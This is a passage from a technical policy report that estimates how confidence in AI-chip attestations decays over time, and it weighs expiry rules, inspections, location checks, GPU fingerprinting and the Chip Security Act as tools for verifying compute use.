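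Experts' ranges can serve as the prior in the earlier calculation of λ from laboratory attacks, but they are easy to overweight. If the regulator treats 0.045 to 0.18, the five-year range for OC4 and OC5 together, as a 95% interval, the matching Gamma prior has *a* of about 8 and *b* of about 77. That prior carries as much weight as 77 product-years of observation, while researchers have accumulated only 14.6. Updating it with those 14.6 product-years and the four breaks observed in them would give an average λ of 0.13, compared with 0.20 under the vaguer prior. The estimates of a few dozen experts, few of them hardware specialists, do not justify that much weight.

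### Combining experts who disagree

An agreed score hides disagreement among experts that a regulator could use. If one expert puts λ at 0.02 and another at 0.50, the simple average is 0.26, which gives an *f* of 64% after five silent years. The geometric mean, which averages the two on a ratio scale, is 0.10 and gives 31%.

The regulator could instead keep both opinions, treat them as equally likely at the start, and update on the five years without a public break. The chance of five such years is 97% if the first expert is right and 65% if the second is. The probability that the first expert is right therefore rises to about 60%, and *f* comes to 39%. This method uses all the information the experts gave, but the regulator has to collect each expert's own estimate before any discussion brings the estimates closer together.

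Weighting the experts equally makes sense only if nobody knows which of them is better. The regulator could find out by asking each expert for 90% intervals on questions with known answers and counting how often the intervals contain the truth. Five questions are too few, because an expert whose intervals contain the truth only half the time would still have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. With 20 questions, the chance of getting at least 16 right falls to 0.6%.

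The questions would have to cover more than AI chips. At the past rate of about 0.6 breaks a year, AMD's SEV family would take roughly 33 years to produce 20 cases. Phones, smartcards and game consoles have longer histories of attacks, but an expert who predicts attacks on them well may still be wrong about a GPU's fused key.

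## Letting confidence expire and renewing it

A regulator can use an estimate of λ to work out how fast its confidence in a chip should fall, but it still has to decide when to stop relying on the chip's attestations and what evidence would justify relying on them again. Many security systems already use expiry dates, but the periods are based on judgement and convenience rather than on a probability of forgery.

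### Decay curves for trust scores

Some network security systems give each device a trust score that falls as time passes since the last check. Shelby (2026), in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, proposes one for drones that switch between radio networks. Each drone has five scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as its identity and the state of its firmware. If a score was *s*₀ at the last check, then *t* years later it is

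*s* = *s*₀ × e^(−*rt*)

where *r* is the decay rate. This is the exponential curve, in which the score loses the same fraction of its value in every equal period. Shelby also gives the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, *k*:

*s* = *s*₀ × e^(−(*rt*)^*k*)

With *k* equal to 1, the two curves are the same. With *k* below 1, the score drops quickly and then levels off, which Shelby considers right for volatile signals such as a device's behaviour. With *k* above 1, the score drops slowly at first and then faster, like a credential nearing its expiry date. The table shows how much of a full score each curve has lost when *r* is 0.10 a year.

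| Years since the last check | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 (exponential) | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 51% | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 15 | 71% | 78% | 89% |

The shape of the decay curve matters most in the first years, when a regulator is most likely to be relying on the chip. Shelby did not measure the shape and adopted an exponential curve for "analytical tractability". The paper describes decay rates only in relative terms, for example as slower on a 5G network with continuous monitoring than on a mesh network with none.

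A score also isn't a probability. In Shelby's worked example, a drone's overall score falls from 0.82 to 0.24 when the drone moves from a mobile network to a low-power one, and repeating every login step raises the score only to 0.50, below the minimum of 0.6. These scores can rank situations, but a regulator can't use them to work out how often a device that scores 0.50 turns out to be compromised, so they can't be used in Bayes' theorem.

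The five protection schemes in the earlier count of laboratory breaks allow a rough test of the shape. A Weibull curve fitted to them gives a *k* of about 1.8, if the unbroken H100 key is treated as having lasted at least 4.2 years. That would mean the break rate rises as a scheme gets older, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.8, so the data fit a constant rate too.

### From a break rate to an expiry date

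If the thing that decays is the secrecy of a key, the regulator no longer needs a free parameter, because it can use λ. The clock also starts when the chip goes on sale rather than at the last check. With no credit for silence, the forgery probability after *t* years is

*f* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

With λ at 0.10, *f* is 9.5% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten. The silence formula gave 31% after five years, so leaving silence out is more cautious.

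Turning the formula around gives the date on which *f* reaches the highest value the regulator can tolerate:

expiry date = −ln(1 − *f*) / λ

That highest value follows from the regulator's decision. Let *p* be the chance of a violation before the attestation arrives, and *a* the highest chance the regulator will accept afterwards. Then the highest tolerable *f* is *a*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *a*)). The table uses the earlier 10% for *p* and 0.10 for λ. Its last column includes credit for silence, with δ at 0.145.

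| Highest acceptable chance of a violation | Highest tolerable *f* | Expiry, no credit for silence | Expiry, with credit for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 6.4 years | 11.5 years |
| 2% | 18% | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 11 months | 12 months |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 33 days | 33 days |

The dispute about whether secret breaks become public matters only to a regulator with a loose limit, because counting the lack of reported breaks as evidence of security nearly doubles the chip's useful life. Under a strict limit, the two expiry dates are almost the same.

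The time to expiry is inversely proportional to λ, so uncertainty about λ matters at every level. The laboratory record gave an average λ of 0.20, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.42. Under the loosest limit in the table, attestations would expire after 3.2 years at the average λ, and after 1.5 to 9.2 years across the interval. A regulator could begin inspecting at the early end of that range and disregard attestations altogether at the late end.

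A chip's expiry date is the point at which the regulator needs more evidence than the attestation provides. The chip itself doesn't change that day, the operator may be honest, and *f* is barely higher than it was the day before.

### Checks that restore some confidence

Suppose the regulator runs a check that would expose a break with probability *d* if one existed. A clean result is then certain if there is no break and has probability 1 − *d* if there is one. By Bayes' theorem, a clean result multiplies the odds of a break by 1 − *d*.

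With yearly checks, *d* at 0.8 and λ at 0.10, *f* is 9.5% just before the first check, which is odds of 0.105. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.2, giving 0.021, or an *f* of 2.1%. Just before the second check, *f* has risen to 11.4%. After a few years, *f* settles into a cycle of about 3% after each check and 12% before the next.

The cycle settles only if *d* is larger than the chance that a new break arrives between two checks, which is 9.5% here. If a yearly check catches a smaller share of breaks than that, doubt rises more slowly, but *f* eventually approaches 100%.

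The regulator can also work out how often to check. Let *O* be the odds that match the highest tolerable *f*, so that *O* = *f*/(1 − *f*). The longest safe interval between checks is

ln[(1 + *O*) / (1 + (1 − *d*)*O*)] / λ

With *d* at 0.8, a regulator that accepts a 5% chance of a violation can wait 4.8 years between checks, while one that accepts 1% has to check every nine months. If *d* is 1, the formula gives the expiry date above, because a perfect check restores confidence in the chip to what it was when the chip was new.

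A *d* of 0.8 may not need a large inspection. If the operator has tampered with 2,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of seven has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. An inspector who always recognises tampering would therefore almost reach 0.8 by opening those seven. An inspector who recognises it only half the time, independently for each accelerator, would need to open 16 to reach 0.8.

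But misses are unlikely to be independent. An inspector who doesn't know the signs of an extraction method will miss it on every machine, every year, and some methods may leave no trace at all. Suppose a fifth of all breaks are undetectable and checks always catch the rest. Undetectable breaks occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, and a clean result never rules them out, so *f* just after a check is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*).

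| Years since sale | *f* with no checks | *f* just after a yearly check, if misses are independent | *f* just after a yearly check, if every check misses the same fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 39% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.6% | 18% |

Checks that miss the same breaks every time and checks whose misses vary both catch 80% of breaks, and after one year they look equally good. After ten years, the checks that repeat the same misses leave about seven times as much doubt. A regulator therefore gains more from varying its inspectors and methods than from repeating one inspection more often.

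### Why a fresh challenge renews nothing

In Shelby's scheme, each new verification restores much of the lost trust, so the score follows a sawtooth pattern. That makes sense for a device's state, such as its firmware, which can change a minute after the device attests. But a new verification can't show that a key is still secret, because a working forgery passes every new challenge. So *d* is 0, and a valid answer leaves *f* unchanged.

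*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos et al., 2026) studies a case in which freshness does matter. An emergency vehicle requests priority at a traffic signal, and a roadside computer, which attests its own software at regular intervals, has to decide before the vehicle arrives. The computer refuses the request if its latest attestation is older than the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction. Under test conditions, this rule refused about a quarter of the combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, always because the evidence was too old rather than because the decision came too late.

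They call their age limit "a policy choice rather than a property of remote attestation". They also assume that an adversary cannot forge the computer's attestations, but a regulator of AI chips can't assume this. Their limit is measured in seconds, while a key's expiry date is set years ahead. An appraiser needs both because they cover different failures.

### Expiry rules already in use

Several large systems already let trust lapse, some after events such as the release of a security update and others after a set time.

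NVIDIA's revocation service reports a device's certificate as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, was valid for one day. An appraiser that doesn't include its own nonce in the query may therefore be relying on a response up to a day old. The certificate of the key that signed the sample response ran from October 2023 to October 2026. NVIDIA can replace that key, but it can't replace the keys fused into its GPUs, and the certificates for those keys run until 9999.

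When Intel fixes a flaw that affects attestation on its processors, it raises the minimum firmware version that counts as current. Processors below that version drop from "up to date" to "out of date", with intermediate ratings for machines that need a changed setting or extra protection in their software. Appraisers can apply the new minimum on the day Intel discloses the flaw, or use the standard schedule, which commonly gives data centres about six months to install the fix. The rating reflects only flaws that Intel knows about and that fit its definition, which excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

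App developers use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is genuine and unmodified. Since 2025, a phone running Android 13 or later earns the highest rating only if it has received a security update within the past year. A phone whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it eventually loses that rating, even if no one has found a flaw in it.

Website certificates expire purely by date, and their maximum lifetime is getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted in April 2025 to cut it in steps. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Supporters gave two reasons that also apply to AI chips. The facts in a certificate become less reliable as it ages, and browsers can't count on revocation checks to catch bad certificates.

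NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations replace a private signing key after one to three years. Its reasons are close to those behind λ: a shorter period gives attackers less time to get past the protections around a key and limits the damage if they succeed. Validations of whole products last longer. Under FIPS 140-3 they last five years, after which NIST moves the product to a historical list and agencies must judge for themselves whether to keep using it. The EU's certification scheme also has a five-year limit, which a certification body can exceed only with a national authority's approval. The scheme lets laboratories reassess an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed.

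| Rule | What lapses | Period | What renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA certificate status | An answer of "good" | One day in the sample | A new query |
| Intel status levels | A rating of "up to date" | Until the next relevant update, often plus about six months | Installing the update |
| Google Play Integrity | The highest rating | One year after the last update | Installing an update |
| Web certificates | The certificate | 200 days, falling to 47 by 2029 | A new certificate |
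| NIST key guidance | A private signing key | One to three years | A new key |
| FIPS 140-3 | A product's validation | Five years | A new validation |
| EU certification | A product's certificate | Up to five years | Reassessment |

Only the last two rows involve anything like a check with a *d* above zero, because in those rows a laboratory examines the product again. The others replace a key, install a repair or repeat the same query. A repair is useful because it closes known weaknesses, but it gives little evidence about unreported ones.

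None of these periods comes with a stated break rate, though each implies one. If a regulator can tolerate an *f* of 9.1%, a five-year certificate is short enough only when λ is below 0.019. That is about a fifth of the rate in the example, and nobody has shown that certified chips are that hard to break.

### Grading the result instead of passing or failing it

An expiry date is easier to use if an appraiser can report something between a pass and a fail. In *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that "Trust is not absolute" and define four grades for each aspect of a device that a verifier has examined. "Affirming" means the verifier supports the claim, "warning" means it has a reservation, and "contraindicated" means the device is explicitly untrustworthy in that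 respect. "None" means the verifier draws no conclusion, for instance because it couldn't interpret part of the evidence.

The verifier sends each grade as a single number that also encodes a reason, taken from either the standard or the verifier's own list. A regulator could therefore give every chip past its expiry date a "warning" with a custom reason, and software that already handles the grades would treat the result with caution.

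The grades do not measure probability, and the scheme does not lower a grade as a key gets older, so a verifier would have to add that rule itself. NVIDIA and Intel, which often act as verifiers for their own chips, have little commercial reason to warn about hardware that is working as designed. A regulator that wants age to count will probably have to calculate the grade on its own server.

### Renewing a key that cannot change

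Replacing a key regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. With λ at 0.10 and a new key every 47 days, *f* would never exceed 1.3%, provided that each theft takes fresh luck or effort. Replacement gives less protection against an attacker with a repeatable method, who can steal each new key as easily as the last. TEE.fail, for example, takes about 15 minutes per server.

Even this limited benefit is unavailable for the secret fused into an AI chip, but there are partial substitutes. A firmware update changes the attestation key that NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's server processors derive from their fused secrets. An attacker who copied only the old derived key can no longer use it, as long as the appraiser rejects the old firmware. But if the attacker has the fused secret, they can derive the new key too. Shen and Qin extracted AMD's equivalent of that secret, so updates no longer restore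 confidence in the processors they attacked.

Another option is to let the certificate expire while the key stays the same. Google does this on newer Android phones. The factory records each phone's public key, and Google's servers later issue short-lived certificates over the internet. If Google comes to distrust a phone, it can stop issuing them. This protects the appraiser by default, because an old certificate expires unless someone renews it, whereas a revocation list protects nobody until someone notices a problem.

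A regulator could copy this arrangement without the manufacturer's help. It would sign its own nine-month certificate for each of the 10,000 accelerators and renew the certificates only after a clean inspection of randomly chosen machines. Automatic renewal would add no protection, because a stolen key would get a new certificate along with the others. The protection comes from the inspection, and the expiry date ensures that nobody can skip it unnoticed.

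Replacing the chip is the only complete renewal, and doing so for the whole fleet would cost about $300 million. Operators already replace AI chips when faster ones arrive, so a regulator could time expiry dates to coincide with those upgrades. The new chips start with an *f* near zero only if their design doesn't share a weakness with the old one.

### When stored attestations become forgeable

A regulator may also need an old attestation, perhaps to show a court or a treaty partner in 2036 what a data centre was running in 2026. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026), a technical note on evidence about AI systems, describes how a large enough quantum computer could calculate the elliptic-curve signing keys of every generation of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips already in use. Anyone with such a computer could then forge a "2026" attestation with any contents. Software cannot replace the fused keys,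 so moving to safer signatures would take a hardware cycle, which lasts years.

Stored attestations could lose their value long before quantum computers threaten them if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 allow attackers to forge elliptic-curve signatures.

The note argues for relying more on mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly. It favours proof systems called STARKs, which rest mostly on hash functions that hold up well against the best known quantum attacks. It concedes that these systems aren't ready for the largest AI models and describes itself as a vision paper. It recommends hybrid systems in the meantime, along with rules for evidence that allow one cryptographic method to replace another.

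Protecting a record is much easier than replacing the scheme that produced it. The regulator can compute one short hash over each day's 10,000 attestations and publish it, or have several independent parties store it. A forger in 2036 could produce a valid signature dated 2026, but the forged statement would not match the published hash. The regulator has to do this before the signatures become forgeable.

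Publishing a hash also preserves the original level of confidence. An attestation signed one year after the chip went on sale has an *f* of 9.5%, and a hash published that day keeps it at 9.5%. Without the hash, a critic in the tenth year could reasonably object that someone may have forged the record at any time since, and *f* would be 63%, the value for a ten-year-old chip.

Publication of a break can lower confidence in the archive as well, even if every record is authentic. Suppose a secret break in the example becomes public five years after the chip went on sale, and the operator had been using it. With λ at 0.10 and δ at 0.145, there is an even chance that the break already existed about 2.6 years after the chip went on sale. The chance that it existed at the end of the first year is 18%, up from an estimate of about 6% the day before publication. When an attack becomes public, a regulator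 should therefore review its old conclusions and give the least weight to the most recent ones.

### Periodic checks in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would add a renewal rule for AI chips to US law. It concerns smuggling, so it is only indirectly relevant to attestation keys.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the first version of the bill, defined a "chip security mechanism" only as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 redraft, added periodic checks and extended the deadline for the main requirement from 180 days to one year. The responsible committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

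The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered in June 2026 for the annual defence bill. It lists the following kinds of mechanism, from which the Commerce Department could choose:

- "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination";
- "periodic attestations" by a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
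- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An attestation in this text is a company's statement about its inventory, and no chip signs it. A company may give one only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This condition is sensible for catching smugglers, but it gives no protection if the company itself is hiding something.

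The amendment doesn't define "periodic," so Commerce could choose any interval. If audits caught 80% of breaks and λ were 0.10, yearly audits would hold *f* at 12% or below, while audits every five years would let it reach about 49%. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A well-prepared operator could bring *d* close to zero, making yearly audits little better than none.

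Counting chips also does not establish whether their keys are still secret. All 10,000 accelerators may be present, but a chip whose key somebody has extracted looks much like any other from the outside. For an audit to renew confidence in attestations, Commerce would have to tell auditors to open some of the servers and look for tampering.

Two provisions would help regulators estimate the break rate. The first would require Commerce to reassess the mechanisms two years after the Act takes effect, and then every year for three years. Each review must estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips or get around the mechanisms at scale. A regulator needs that figure for a fleet, and public research provides it only for a few attacks. The second provision is a duty to tell the government when a mechanism fails or shows signs of tampering. The committee's March 2026 version, as Rehman quotes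 it, said that the final rule "includes" this duty, but the June amendment says only that the rule "may include" it. Without the duty, fewer breaks would come to light, and the regulator could put less weight on an absence of reports.

The amendment also would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It would not cover chips inside the United States, so it would apply to the example's data centre only if that were abroad.

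In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the legislation, said in an interview that Nvidia staff had told him the company could track its chips, though never in writing. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports Nvidia's announcement at the end of November that companies outside the United States renting out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

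The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that it was the first time Scott had signalled support for them. Negotiators expected to publish the final text within days, and its wording may differ from the June amendment.

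If the Act passes in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have until December 2027 to issue its final rule and until December 2028 to complete the first review. Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. By then, an H100 sold in October 2022 would be eight years old.

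## What a second source of evidence adds

A regulator whose confidence in a chip has expired can run a renewal check, which gives evidence about whether the key is still secret. It can also seek *corroboration*, evidence for the attested claim from a source other than the attestation. In the example, the claim is that all 10,000 accelerators run the approved firmware and log what they train. A month of power readings that match the logs would support that claim but give no information about the key.

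Unlike a clean renewal check, corroboration doesn't change *f*, and it covers only the chips and the period that somebody observed. An inspection can provide both a renewal check and corroboration. Looking for an interposer under a memory module tests whether the key is safe, and comparing the operator's job records with the logs tests the claim.

### How much a pass is worth

Let *q* be the probability that a violator whose attestations have passed would also pass the second source. Let *a* be the probability that an honest operator would fail it. (In the expiry formula, *a* was the highest acceptable chance of a violation. Here it is a false-alarm rate.) A pass multiplies the odds of a violation by

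*q* / (1 − *a*)

With *f* at 31%, a valid attestation left a 3.3% chance of a violation, or odds of 1 to 29. If *q* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.05, a pass from the second source multiplies those odds by 0.21 and leaves a 0.7% chance of a violation.

That result assumes that a way past the attestation gives the operator no help with the second source. A *common cause* is a single weakness or action that defeats both. If the violator has one with probability *c*, then *q* in the formula becomes

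*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*

With *c* at 0.5, this comes to 0.6, and the chance of a violation falls only to 2.1%. The table starts from a 3.3% chance and keeps *a* at 0.05. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of a common cause, *c* | Chance of a violation after a pass, if *q* = 0.2 | Chance of a violation after a pass, if *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
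| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

An imprecise source that shares little with the attestation is more useful than a precise one that shares a lot. With *c* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.2, the regulator's final estimate of the chance of a violation is 1.0%, compared with 1.8% when *c* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. In the last row, a pass slightly raises this estimate, because honest operators sometimes fail and these violators never do.

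The regulator has to judge *c* for violators who can forge attestations, because no other violators would produce a valid one. It should therefore list the ways this operator could have forged its attestation and ask whether the second source would still work in each case.

An operator that fails the second check is still more likely to be honest than not. The failure raises the chance of a violation from 3.3% to 36% if the sources are independent, and to 22% if *c* is 0.5. An honest operator that faces a monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate also has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, generally sets a lower false-alarm rate, around 1%, because inspectors have to follow up each alarm. Its safeguards glossary also says that an anomaly in a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors check the material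 itself to find out.

The second source must also bear on the same claim. An operator that skips logging on 2,000 accelerators has no reason to move them, so it will pass every location check. For the logging rule, *q* is therefore 1, and passing a location check adds no evidence of compliance.

### Are the six layers independent?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One uses the chip's own security features, including attestation. Two use devices outside the chip. Network taps log a sample of the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

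Six layers make 15 pairs, which the table groups by what could defeat both layers. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured the overlap.

| Pair | What could defeat both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features and network taps | Encrypted traffic that the regulator can read only with a key from the operator; a dishonest chipmaker, if the taps are built into its hardware | Moderate |
| Chip features and power sensors | A backdoor in the chip, if the regulator uses the same model to check declared work | Low to moderate |
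| Chip features and any staff-based layer (3 pairs) | A small, loyal team that holds the forgery method | Low |
| Network taps and power sensors | Tampering with the enclosures or with a shared analysis cluster; a fake workload that fits the declaration | High |
| Taps or sensors and any staff-based layer (6 pairs) | A small, loyal team that tampers with the devices | Low |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Intimidation, or a secret that the staff concerned don't know | High |
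| Intelligence and either whistleblowers or interviews (2 pairs) | A small, loyal team, although an agency can also intercept its messages | Moderate |

The claim that the layers are independent is well supported between the chip, the outside devices and the staff, but less well within each group. A regulator with all six layers should count them as roughly three sources.

Suppose each of the three staff-based layers would miss a violation half the time. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same violation one time in eight. But if the accomplices in 40% of violations are too few and too loyal for any layer to reach, all three will miss the same violation at least 40% of the time.

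The dependence between chip attestations and staff reports can help the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an attacker may need people to find hardware flaws, tamper with chips or alter a design, and any of them could reveal the attack. Extracting 2,000 keys one at a time would involve more people than using a purchased class break, so staff reports are better at catching violators that break chips individually.

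### What meters, taps and staff can observe

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the operator declares 2,000 of its accelerators idle and trains on them anyway, the data centre's load will rise by as much as 1.4 megawatts, about a fifth of what the whole fleet can draw. The regulator's own meter should detect that. Hiding 100 accelerators would add only 1%, which the regulator could easily mistake for measurement error.

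The operator could instead declare a fake job for the 2,000 chips, so that the power readings match. The regulator would then need to re-run random segments of the declared work on computers it trusts and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, so further tests are needed. The regulator can convert the code to run on a different make of chip, which reduces the risk from a backdoor in the operator's model.

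Network taps could catch work that a meter can't distinguish from other work. But the strongest version would capture all the traffic between chips, which would require redesigning hardware that manufacturers often package with the chip. Taps further away capture less. Taps also need unencrypted data or the decryption key, so encrypting the traffic to protect a company's secrets could prevent them from reading it.

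These devices are mostly unbuilt or untested for this purpose. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators could probably get around them for now, as they could with the chip's own features. The paper rates staff-based methods as the most ready for use but describes their effectiveness as unclear.

Staff are more likely to report a violation when more of them know about it. Published author lists, which give a rough idea of how many people work on a large AI model, name 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 94% with 287 people, 18% with 20 and 5% with five, so a whistleblower programme is unlikely to catch an operator that needs only five people to suppress the logs.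 AI could reduce the number of people involved by taking over engineering work, although data centres would still need builders and maintenance staff.

### Location checks signed by the chip

Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on its response time. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is a poor alternative because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

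*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that a host can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal travels. A fast reply therefore shows that the responding device is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Precision depends on having landmarks nearby. In the paper's tests, response times from a rented GPU in Bulgaria to 30 landmarks ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik. A test of another GPU used 169 probes around the world, one of which was discarded because it had reported an impossible time. The rest placed the GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

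Timing shows only that some device near the landmark replied. If the device proves its identity by signing with the chip's own key, someone who has extracted that key can move the chip elsewhere and leave a cheap computer near the landmark to sign the replies. Key extraction is then a common cause of failure for both checks, with *c* close to 1. A ping can catch an ordinary smuggler who can't extract keys, but it has almost no value against the violators that a valid attestation hasn't already ruled out.

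Nvidia's own location software, Fleet Intelligence, has the same weakness. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software uses the GPUs' confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia originally described it as an optional service that customers install themselves, with read-only data that is "customer managed and customizable". Nvidia now requires overseas companies that rent out its chips to use it for US government audits. Unless Nvidia has changed the design, the company under audit still installs the software on its own machines, and Nvidia supplies the key, the software and the servers.

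### The dispute over location checks

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University policy research centre, concludes that the best option is a central system of pings, with physical inspections to investigate leads. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and rated pings above inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. Pings also become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. But the report warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, and expects them mainly to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs.

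Two of its recommendations would reduce common causes. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party would run the landmark and reporting servers. Nvidia would then no longer check its own customers on its own servers. Neither change would help if someone had extracted the chip's key.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check adds a layer of defence, because an early sign of suspicious activity lets officials investigate sooner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found timing checks harder to fake than GPS and precise enough for export controls. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends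 combining it with a central registry of chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill rules out requiring kill switches, in response to the worry that location checks could become a way to disable chips remotely.

The industry, however, has doubts about feasibility. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the bill isn't currently a viable solution and risks doing more harm than good.

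The two sides are partly discussing different adversaries. Supporters have smugglers in mind, most of whom probably can't extract a fused key, so *f* is low for them and a cheap check that catches the careless ones may well be worth $1 million. The operator in the example has 10,000 chips to experiment on, so the case for using pings against it is much weaker.

Investigators already have one source of evidence that doesn't rely on the chip's key. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. A tracker works only until someone finds it, and only for shipments that officials chose in advance.

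### Identifying a chip without its key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing the signature with a physical fingerprint. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. The proposed program makes the GPU's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from chip to chip.

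Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer or regulator would run the program with many random inputs, called seeds, and store the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, compare its answer with the stored one and time the reply. Each seed can be used only once, because the operator could save the answer and replay it.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. From a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of the two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% interval from 98.5% to 100%.

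The test was small compared with a fleet of 10,000 chips. At 98.5%, each round of checks would produce about 150 mismatches even if every chip were in place. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs per chip, and they haven't tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing or changes in temperature. Recording fingerprints for enough seeds to run a weekly check over five years would take about 1.7 hours per chip, at eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed.

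Timing is a harder problem because the program takes 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal needs to cross a continent. An operator that found a way to run it 10% faster would gain 0.29 seconds, enough for a message to travel to the other side of the world and back. The method also fails if someone can simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's design, so they can't rule this out. They suggest developing many programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an operator can't prepare for all of them.

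*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a different profile, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. On one GPU, the profile barely changed during six hours at full load. The method also revealed differences in memory layout between three generations of Nvidia chip, the V100, H200 and B200, so it could expose a provider that substituted an older model. But the two individual GPUs it told apart, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, were different products. The paper relies on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model. Its guarantee covers only cooperative hosts, and the regulator can't assume that a host will cooperate.

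A fingerprint doesn't use the key, so *c* is much lower than for a signed ping. But it only supports claims about which chip is answering and where it is. An accelerator running unapproved firmware could compute its fingerprint correctly while the operator forged its attestation, so fingerprints wouldn't corroborate the logging claim.

### When a genuine machine answers for another

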